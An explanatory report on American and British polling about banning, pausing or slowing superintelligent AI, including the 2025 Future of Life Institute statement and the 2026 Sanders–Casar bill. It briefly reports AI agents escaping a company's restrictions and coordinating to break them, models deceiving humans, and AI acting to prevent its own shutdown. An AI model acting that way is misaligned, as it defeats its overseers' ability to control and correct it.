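# Public support and elite resistance to prohibiting superintelligence

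## What would a ban on superintelligence prohibit, and who is asking for it?

A ban on superintelligence would prohibit anyone from developing artificial intelligence (AI) that surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Supporters argue that no one knows how to control such a system, and that an uncontrolled one could destroy humanity or permanently take power from it. Researchers and philosophers have discussed the danger for decades, but calls for a ban reached mainstream politics only recently. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a prohibition. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill for a permanent ban in the United States. In polls in the United States and other countries, majorities support banning, pausing or slowing this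 kind of AI, but few legislators, governments or technology leaders have endorsed a ban.

Superintelligence has no settled legal meaning. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release from the Future of Life Institute, defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. This is a higher threshold than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that would equal human reasoning. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on 3 September 2026 that the company's new model, Astra, could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.

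Politicians also use the word "superintelligence" loosely. President Donald Trump said at the United Nations on 22 September 2026 that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word artificial "makes it sound fake" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Under that usage, a ban on superintelligence would ban all AI, which none of the main campaigns wants.

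### Bans, pauses, slowdowns and standards

People often use the word "ban" for any of five different demands.

| Position | What it demands | When development may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Nobody may develop superintelligence | Never |
| Conditional ban | Nobody may develop superintelligence until stated conditions hold | Once they hold, for example scientific consensus on safety and public consent |
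| Pause | Developers halt work on AI above some level of capability | After a fixed time, or once rules or safety evidence exist |
| Slowdown | Developers advance at a reduced pace | Throughout |
| Mandatory standards | Developers must meet legal safety and security requirements | Throughout, for those who comply |

A ban, whether permanent or conditional, targets systems that nobody has built yet, so companies could in principle keep selling and improving their current models for some time after it passed. A pause takes effect immediately and at a lower level of capability. In the best-known example, a 2023 open letter, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. A March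 2026 draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes both this letter and the 2025 statement to justify a different measure, a moratorium on building AI data centers.

Several heads of AI companies have said they would support a pause or a slowdown if their rivals joined. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders collected both remarks in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Neither remark commits the speaker to a ban, and neither condition concerns whether the technology is safe.

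Mandatory standards are less restrictive still. Sen. Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, a Republican proposal, would place a duty of care on AI developers, requiring them to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users. Developers who met that duty could build systems as powerful as they liked.

The Sanders–Casar bill combines several of these measures. A legislator might support its safety rules but not its ban, or accept a one-year pause but not an indefinite prohibition, so support for one part is weak evidence of support for the rest.

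### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

In a one-sentence statement from the Future of Life Institute, signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold: scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the system controllable, and the project has "strong public buy-in". Neither scientific consensus nor public support alone would be enough to lift the prohibition. The statement does not specify who would judge the consensus, what vote or survey would demonstrate buy-in, or how a government would detect a violation.

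This is a conditional ban, although its supporters describe it in different ways. In Hardin's press release, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, says that experts want to ban superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who signed, says in the same release that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. On Russell's reading, the Statement is close to a very demanding safety standard. But under most standards a developer may proceed once it has met the rules, whereas the Statement would require all developers to stop until both scientists and the public are persuaded.

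The signatories were unusually diverse politically. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed from the American right. So did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under both George W. Bush and Obama. The religious signatories included Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* describes Moore as one of Trump's earliest supporters and treats his signature as evidence of concern on the religious right. (The institute donates to Transformer's publisher.) Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, signed alongside five Nobel laureates, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry and Meghan Markle.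 On the same day, the institute released a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence at least until scientists agree that it is safe.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. According to Axios, Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The bill's ban is permanent unless Congress changes the law. Neither a scientific finding nor a public vote would lift it, and in this respect the sponsors went further than the 2025 signatories.

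Sanders and Casar justified the bill by pointing to recent failures to control AI. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited an episode in July 2026 in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. It also quoted earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause development if their models outpaced their safeguards, and presented the bill as a way to hold the companies to those promises.

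The bill would also pause work on advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause covers systems whose training takes 10^25 or more arithmetic operations, a count lawmakers use as a rough measure of capability. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Casar stressed that the pause would not stop all AI, and spoke of the medical breakthroughs the technology might bring.

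A licensing system would follow the pause. A company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit its plans before starting development and obtain final approval before releasing a system to the public. An advisory board of experts would assist the department. The department's staff would monitor the most capable systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence that was built.

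Casar also drew attention to what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call reports that these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. It is not quite clear how the bill would treat a system that had them. Roll Call reports a ban on such systems, while Stan, drawing on the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters because a flat ban on systems able to deceive people would cover AI far less capable than superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that AI companies and Britain's AI Security Institute have already disclosed misbehavior by existing models, in one case an AI tool that used deception to reach its objective.

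A company that broke or evaded the rules would face forced dissolution (the "corporate death penalty"), and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. In their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The bill would commit the United States to preventing superintelligence worldwide through international agreements, coordination with allies and tools such as export controls. The new department would share this work with the State Department. The domestic pause would take effect even without a treaty, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, had objected to that.

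#### How the definition changed

The 3 September summary defined superintelligence as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or one that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Accounts of the 23 September text describe a narrower definition. Stan describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes one that exceeds human cognitive ability.

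The summary's definition is broader than the later one because "match" includes AI that only equals people, meaning AGI, and "a broad range" is easier to meet than "most". A model that could write, program and do mathematics as well as a capable professional might have met the summary's definition but not the later one. If Brockman had been right about Astra, the earlier wording would arguably have banned a product that OpenAI released the same day the sponsors published that wording.

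Some of this change may be only paraphrase. On 3 September the press release already described systems that "surpass human intelligence", while the summary said "match or exceed", so the sponsors' office was not using the terms strictly. Both versions also leave open which humans a system is compared with. "Human cognitive performance" could mean that of an average adult, an expert, or the best person in each field. The Future of Life Institute's definition, by contrast, requires a system to outperform all humans, and Sanders, in a post announcing the bill, wrote of a mind "smarter than any human".

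Both versions contain a second test, under which a system also counts as superintelligence if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The September summary gave overthrowing or undermining the US government as an example, and according to the later accounts, the bill also names the destruction of humanity. A regulator could thus prohibit a system for what it was able to do to people, even if it did poorly at many human tasks.

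### The campaigning organizations

Four organizations do much of the public campaigning, and they do not all ask for the same thing. The Future of Life Institute has changed its demands over time. It organized the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and the 2025 Statement calling for a conditional ban, and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI safety rules.

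ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligence, works mainly through legislators. It drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the British Parliament as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law. The bill defines superintelligence by loss of control instead of intelligence. It covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. The bill would also restrict precursors to such systems, create criminal offenses punishable by large fines or imprisonment, and require the government to seek a global ban. According to Pinsent Masons, ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar laws.

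The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, wants an international agreement to halt development toward superintelligence. It believes a halt in one country would not be enough, because a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. PauseAI, a protest movement that began in 2023, asks governments for a treaty that pauses the training of the most powerful general-purpose systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. The pause would have no fixed end date, so in practice it comes close to the conditional ban in the 2025 Statement.

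### The public, decision-makers and technology elites

The gap between public support and elite resistance involves three groups. The public means the adults pollsters survey, especially voters. Decision-makers are the legislators, legislative staff, ministers and senior officials who can make or block laws. Technology elites are the founders, executives, investors and leading researchers in the AI industry.

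Rice, Mullen and the former Irish president Mary Robinson lent the Statement prestige, but they do not belong to the second group, because all three had left office and none could vote on a bill. The third group has less clear boundaries. Hinton and Bengio are among the leading researchers and favor a prohibition. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, who spoke in a personal capacity. These employees do not run the industry, so their support reveals little about the views of those who do.

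Two claims about strategy depend on how these groups react. The first is that calling for a ban hurts its advocates' standing more with decision-makers than with voters. Evidence that officials dislike the idea is not enough to establish this. Decision-makers must also stop listening to advocates they would have heard out on a milder demand, and voters must penalize those advocates less. Brendan Steinhauser's reaction to the Sanders–Casar bill illustrates the concern. Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban. However, Steinhauser is an advocate, not a decision-maker, and the remark does not show that anyone in Congress stopped listening.

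The other claim is that ban advocacy risks turning AI safety into a partisan issue. This would happen through partisan coding, in which voters come to associate a position with one party and the other party's supporters reject it for that reason. Bannon and Rice both signed the Statement of 2025. The 2026 bill's two sponsors are both from the progressive left, and Cappelletti reads the bill partly as a sign of how that wing will approach AI before the November midterms and the 2028 presidential race. But a week before unveiling it, Sanders appeared at an AI conference that Bannon and other Republicans also attended. For the claim to hold, Republican voters or legislators would have to turn against AI restrictions because of who is proposing them, and their opposition would have to spread from the ban to milder safety measures.

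## How many people say they support a ban, a pause or a slowdown?

When pollsters ask Americans directly, roughly six in ten support a pause or a ban, or oppose building superintelligence (58% to 68% in surveys taken between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026). About the same share think AI is developing too fast, but only about three in ten think nobody should ever build AI that surpasses humans.

### The pace of development

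Independent pollsters have mostly asked how fast AI is developing. In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from NORC's randomly recruited panel. Sixty-four percent thought AI in the United States was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Another 27% thought the pace was about right (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

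The Pew Research Center had asked 5,119 adults a similar question in February. Its *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 63% answered "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% were not sure. The "too fast" share was almost identical in the AP-NORC poll, where the three answers add up to 99% and hardly anyone went unclassified. Undecided people therefore do not seem to inflate the majority, although the polls were seven months apart. Dataconomy reports a higher figure, 71%, from a YouGov poll for *The Economist*, in which 51% also felt that AI was advancing faster than they had expected.

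A person's answer about the pace of AI development is weak evidence that they support any law. The question covers all AI, including chatbots and self-driving trucks, and people can give the same answer for unrelated reasons. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own, but a ban on superintelligence would do little to stop self-driving trucks.

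### Slower development in exchange for safety

Support is higher when pollsters present slower development as a trade-off for safety. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that studies technological competition between countries, asked adults to choose between safety and speed. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules.

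Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind, and its question was about *maintaining* rules, so a respondent could have chosen that answer just to keep existing protections. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% of respondents must therefore have been willing to accept slower progress for the sake of safety while also wanting their country to stay ahead.

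Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development, and 9% opposed it. That majority is larger than any these polls found for a pause or a ban, but the question was about mandatory standards rather than a halt.

Two other polls made caution sound especially attractive. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and "get it right the first time", even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted companies to develop it quickly and accept mistakes along the way. Someone could choose the first answer because they wanted AI that worked, without caring much about how fast it was developed. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) describes a Fox News poll that did give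 a serious argument for speed, the need to stay ahead of countries like China. Only two in ten registered voters preferred rapid advancement, while eight in ten favored a careful approach to managing AI's risks.

### A pause or a ban

The Future of Life Institute released the most detailed survey about superintelligence in October 2025, around the time of its Statement. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs and communications firm, surveyed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October. Before answering, respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that supporters promised enormous benefits, that critics warned of extreme risks, and that many researchers thought superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Their answers may differ from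 what they would have said without this briefing.

Two different questions in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) each produced a figure of 64%. One asked how developers should proceed with superhuman AI. In response, 30% of adults said that nobody should ever develop it, and about another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Slightly more than half of the combined 64% would therefore accept superhuman AI under some conditions. Their position is close to the conditional ban in the 2025 Statement, though the survey did not mention public consent as a condition.

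The other question asked people to rate several approaches to advanced AI separately, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose". An immediate pause until developers proved the technology safe had 64% support, and slow, heavily regulated development had 73%, so at least 37% of adults supported both. Development cannot both stop and continue slowly, so many respondents were probably expressing a general wish for caution and would have accepted either policy.

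In the same survey, only 5% thought companies should develop the technology "as quickly as possible". The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes this as the share who support the status quo of fast, unregulated development. Bryson Gillette counted 16% of adults as "bought in" to superhuman AI, a group that also includes people content to leave development to normal business processes. This is arguably a better measure of support for the status quo.

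Fewer people wanted to forbid less capable systems. For expert-level AI, which the survey defined as AI that performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, 17% said "never" and 40% wanted a halt until developers could show it was safe and controllable. How a law defines superintelligence therefore matters. As first summarized, the Sanders–Casar bill covered AI that merely matched human performance, so it would have permanently banned systems that only about one in six Americans wanted banned forever.

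People who knew more about what AI can already do were more opposed to superhuman AI. Of those who scored high on a 16-item test, 72% wanted it never developed, or developed only after it was proven safe, compared with 49% of those who scored low. But respondents earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. The test therefore partly measured awareness of the dangers, which makes the link with opposition less surprising. Among respondents who worked in AI or machine learning, however, 52% supported unrestricted development.

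In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68% supported the proposal to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently, while 25% opposed it. The firm published the result on 9 September, two weeks before the sponsors unveiled the bill, so voters were responding to an outline. Common Dreams does not quote the question, so it is hard to judge how much the wording raised support.

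Bryson Gillette ran another survey on the subject later that month, of 1,000 registered voters. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the firm defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. It also reports that 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over such a system. The question about companies did not mention a law, so some voters who opposed companies building superintelligence might still object to a federal ban, and some might accept a government project to build it.

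### How support changes with the demand

The table arranges the main American results roughly from the mildest position to the strictest.

| Sponsor and date | Sample | Question or proposal | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Labow; Fortune |
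| Pew, 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 adults | Is AI advancing "too quickly", "too slowly" or "at about the right pace"? | 63% too quickly, 19% right pace, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure | Pew Research Center |
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September 2026 | US adults | Require companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose | Quinnipiac University Poll |
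| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | US adults | Maintain safety and data security rules, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" | 80% maintain rules, 9% develop as quickly as possible, 11% unsure | Vigers and Lall |
| Future of Life Institute, 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 adults | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% support | Future of Life Institute |
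| Future of Life Institute, same survey | 2,000 adults | Develop superhuman AI never, or only once it is safe and controllable | 64%, including 30% never | Bryson Gillette |
| Bryson Gillette, late September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose | Mousicos |
| Data for Progress, released 9 September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose | Common Dreams |

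Support falls as the demand becomes stricter. At least 80% support safety rules, and about 64% support a pause or a conditional ban, the same share who think AI is developing too fast. Support drops most for the strictest option, "never", which only 30% chose.

The Data for Progress result seems to contradict this, because 68% supported a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently. The most likely explanation is that the proposal combined a permanent ban with a temporary pause, and voters had to accept or reject both together. Someone who wanted to halt development until rules existed, but was undecided about a permanent ban, could reasonably support it. If the 2025 figures still hold, about three in ten Americans want a permanent ban for its own sake, and roughly another third might accept one because it would stop development for now.

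These results each concern a single proposal or technology. In other polls, people have to choose between policies, which is harder. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarizes its own September poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that majorities prefer mandatory standards to deregulation.

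The estimates of support for a ban come from fewer and less independent pollsters than the estimates about pace. Universities, news organizations and research centers ran most of the polls about pace and standards. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition, and the firm that conducted its 2025 survey also produced the 58% figure in 2026. This does not make the numbers wrong, and the institute's description of superhuman AI mentioned benefits as well as risks.

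### The trend since 2023

Concern about the pace of AI development has probably grown. In 2023 about half of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 63% and 64% in the two polls from 2026. The rise seems to have come before 2026. The figure barely moved between February and September of that year, even though OpenAI's agents broke out of the company's restrictions in July and Sanders and Casar announced their bill in early September. Pew found that 49% of Americans used chatbots in 2026, up from 33% in 2024, but this familiarity has evidently not made the public comfortable with the speed of development.

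Support for restrictions has changed less. After the open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause, YouGov tested three descriptions of the idea and found 58% to 61% in support and 19% to 23% opposed. In April, Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked 2,444 adults a similar question. It said that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, whereas one YouGov version had mentioned more than 1,000, and it added that other technology leaders disagreed. Support was lower, at 51%, with 25% opposed and 20% neutral.

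Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral wording might explain the lower figure. That is plausible, but one of YouGov's versions also included a statement of opposition and still drew 60% support. Differences in the samples or answer options may also have contributed. The 64% who supported an immediate pause in 2025 are only slightly above YouGov's range. More than six in ten Americans already supported a ban on developing AI smarter than humans in 2023, before the Statement or the Sanders–Casar bill, and the results from 2025 and 2026 fall on both sides of that level.

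Comparisons between pollsters require some caution. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 55% of adults favored a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, while 41% opposed it. Three months later, Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question and found 70% in favor and 21% opposed. GPT-4 came out in between and may have shifted opinion, but different methods could also produce a 15-point gap. The share who think AI is developing too fast has also risen by about 15 points, so part of that increase may come from differences in pollsters and methods.

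There is firmer evidence that Americans have become more pessimistic about AI's effects. In April 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary of earlier polls, Quinnipiac found that 44% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good and 38% expected the opposite. By September 2026 Quinnipiac's figures were 53% and 34%, little changed from its March poll. Earlier polls differ too much to serve as a reliable baseline. Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that 48% expected more good than harm, while Monmouth, which described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", found only 9%.

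Fear of extinction has fluctuated in polls. In YouGov's polling, the share of Americans at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race fell from 46% in 2023 to 37% in March 2025. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Some of that increase may reflect the events of 2026, but it is also much easier to agree that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival than that it might "end the human race".

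Rethink Priorities warned that people asked about a complicated and unfamiliar topic might form "pseudo-opinions" on the spot, which is another reason to read the early figures cautiously. In its 2023 survey, 72% of adults said they worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. Three years of news coverage have probably given more people a considered view, but overall support for a ban has stayed about the same.

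### Outside the United States

All of these percentages describe Americans. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing concern after a week of warnings about its risks. But people who worry about AI don't necessarily support a ban. In the American polls, far more people feared for human survival in September 2026 (73%) than had said "never" a year earlier (30%).

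American totals are also a poor guide to opinion in the European Union or China, because several of the US questions depend on the country's position in the AI industry. Fox News, for example, asked voters to weigh caution against staying ahead of China. Europeans have no such lead, and Chinese respondents would be on the other side of the race. These polls don't show whether majorities in the EU or China would support a ban. This matters to the campaign because MIRI, PauseAI and the sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill all want international agreements, which would require the consent of other governments.

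## Do the polls show firm support for prohibition?

Firm support for prohibition is much smaller than the majorities in polls that ask about only one proposal. When pollsters also offer a milder policy, 21% to 30% of Americans choose to ban or stop the development of more powerful AI, and most of the others choose safety standards or a slowdown. But a clear majority prefers a ban to leaving AI unregulated. Many people seem to support a ban only when no other restriction is offered.

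### Standards, a ban or no regulation

The best evidence comes from the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that conducts polling on AI. On 10 and 11 June 2026 it surveyed 1,007 likely voters online and had them choose between three policies, two at a time. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording:

- **No regulation:** AI systems would face no requirements, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity.
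- **Mandatory standards** ("regulatory guardrails"): companies would have to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models. These would include guardrails to stop AI from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control.
- **Ban:** building systems more powerful than existing ones would be illegal "for the time being", until more research had proved that they would be safe.

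The institute asked a parallel set of questions about data centers in the respondent's own community.

| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% standards | 8% no regulation | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% ban | 17% no regulation | 19% |
| Ban or standards | 21% ban | 66% standards | 13% |
| Local data centers: ban or no AI rules | 57% ban | 21% no AI rules | 22% |
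| Local data centers: AI guardrails or no AI rules | 73% guardrails | 6% no AI rules | 20% |
| Local data centers: ban or AI guardrails | 38% ban | 47% guardrails | 15% |

Standards won every pairing in which they appeared. A ban beat no regulation by 46 points but lost to standards by 45. The three AI results are consistent, because a voter who ranked standards first, a ban second and no regulation last would have voted with the majority each time.

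In the two questions about a ban, 63% of voters chose it over no regulation, but only 21% chose it over standards. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42% of voters picked the ban in the first case but not in the second. Even if all 13% who answered "not sure" the second time came from this group, 29% of voters switched from the ban to standards. At most a third of the people who chose the ban over no regulation also preferred it to standards.

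The same people may not have answered both questions. The AI Policy Institute says it asked only part of the sample some questions, to compare different wordings. The toplines give a smaller sample size for two questions about voting and party, but not for any of the pairings, so everyone probably answered all the pairings. If the institute split the sample at random, the minimum of 42% would still be a fair estimate for likely voters as a whole, though with a larger margin of error.

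The institute concludes that support for the ban "reads like a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". The numbers are consistent with that, but they probably understate support for a ban on superintelligence, because the ban in the survey was much wider, covering every system more powerful than those that existed in June 2026. OpenAI's Astra, released three months later, would presumably have been illegal, as would a routine update that made a chatbot somewhat better at programming. Someone could oppose so wide a ban and still want to prohibit AI that surpasses humans. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, nearly twice as many people said "never" to superhuman AI as to expert-level AI.

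In another respect, the ban was milder than some real proposals because it was temporary, whereas the Sanders–Casar bill would prohibit superintelligence permanently. A poll that asked voters to choose between a permanent ban and standards might find even less support for the ban, or it might find more if the ban applied only to superintelligence. The June survey does not show which effect is larger.

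The way the poll described standards also helped them win. Voters read that models would have to include guardrails preventing AI from evading human control, but not that these guardrails might fail. Campaigners for a ban believe nobody yet knows how to build them. A voter who believed the description could expect the main benefit of a ban without giving up better AI.

Standards also address the misuse of existing AI systems, which a ban on future systems would not. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of adults worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The larger group may well prefer a rule against AI helping anyone make bioweapons to a halt on new models.

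How many voters fall back on a ban probably depends on whether they trust the alternative. In the June survey, respondents preferred required government review of advanced models to voluntary review (65% to 22%) and government-led safety standards to company-led ones (62% to 24%). Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 43% of adults thought industry-drafted rules were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% mainly to protect the public. The standards that respondents preferred to the ban, by 66% to 21%, were mandatory, and voluntary ones would probably have done worse.

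The federal government has so far chosen voluntary measures. On 29 September 2026 President Trump announced an agreement under which AI companies would police themselves, with outside safety assessments and stricter internal controls but no new federal rules, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). That policy falls between the "standards" and "no regulation" options in the June survey. The AI Policy Institute did not ask respondents to choose between a ban and voluntary measures, so support for a ban over current policy could be anywhere from roughly 21% to 63%.

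### Why a ban on data centers keeps more of its support

Support for banning local data centers also fell when voters could choose guardrails, from 57% to 38%. The AI Policy Institute publicized this result in *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026). But the fall was less than half as large as the one for the ban on more powerful AI, which kept one-third of its support, compared with two-thirds for the data center ban.

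A likely reason is that the guardrails did not address the main complaints about data centers. They covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and help for displaced workers. Many people oppose data centers because they blame them for higher electricity prices, which safety rules for AI models would not lower. Standards and a ban on AI, by contrast, both addressed the same fear, so one could easily replace the other.

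Direct questions about data centers produce larger majorities here too. Claims Journal reports that 72% of adults in Quinnipiac's September poll would oppose a new data center in their community, up from 65% in March. The 38% who still wanted a ban in June when offered guardrails are a better estimate of how many people would refuse a compromise on AI rules, though a compromise on electricity prices might win over some of them too.

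### Stopping or slowing down

Quinnipiac asked adults which of four options came closest to their view of what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no opinion. Claims Journal reports that Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points.

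Nearly eight in ten Americans want either to slow or to stop AI development, but only about 30% chose to stop. Their condition for restarting was also fairly easy to meet. Companies could resume once their systems' safety "can be evaluated", which requires less than proof that the systems are safe, and much less than a scientific consensus. Some of the 30% might be satisfied with a pause of a few months while the government set up a testing program.

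Quinnipiac's 30% is still higher than the 21% who chose a ban over standards in June, but several differences between the polls could explain the gap. Quinnipiac's option applied to "powerful" systems and set an easier condition for lifting the halt. Quinnipiac also interviewed all adults instead of likely voters, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of the company's restrictions in July. There is no good way to separate these effects, so the two figures do not show that support for a halt grew over the summer.

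A slowdown would restrict companies more than standards alone would, because a developer that met the standards could still work as fast as it liked. The 47% who want a slowdown therefore want more than standards, and they might be disappointed by a law that required safety tests but let companies set the pace.

CBS News published a poll on 18 September, two weeks after Sanders and Casar announced their bill, and summarized it as showing that the public wants to slow AI development but not stop it. Most Americans in the poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Evidently, many people share the ban campaign's central fear but still oppose a halt. One possible explanation is that they also have hopes for the technology. The same poll found optimism about scientific advances from AI, although pessimism about AI outweighed optimism overall.

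### How questions and samples affect the results

The June survey appears to show overwhelming support for a conditional ban. In it, 82% of likely voters agreed that AI companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control over them, and only 8% disagreed. Yet in the same survey, respondents preferred standards to a ban by 45 points.

Part of the explanation is agree–disagree bias, also called acquiescence. Some people tend to agree with any reasonable-sounding statement, especially when they are in a hurry or have not thought about the subject. Survey designers can check for this by including statements that point in opposite directions. The AI Policy Institute's three statements about control all pointed the same way, and none mentioned a drawback. The other two called for a guaranteed "off switch" (86% agreed) and for Congress to address the risk of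 losing control of AI (84%).

Acquiescence is unlikely to explain the whole result. Even if three in ten of the people who agreed did so out of habit, the rest would still make up 57% of the sample. Americans also readily disagree with some statements that are hostile to AI, which they would do less if they agreed with anything a pollster put to them. In a July 2026 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% disagreed that it would be wrong to create AI regardless of the potential benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create AI.

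Earlier questions can also influence later answers, and sponsors with a cause may order questions to their advantage, sometimes without meaning to. For example, Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a poll for a progressive advocacy group, lists a question about whether people could soon use AI dangerously, "for instance" by developing nuclear weapons or blackmailing users, and 63% said yes. The next question listed is whether companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before release. If respondents saw the questions in that order, they had just answered a question about weapons and blackmail when they considered the policy.

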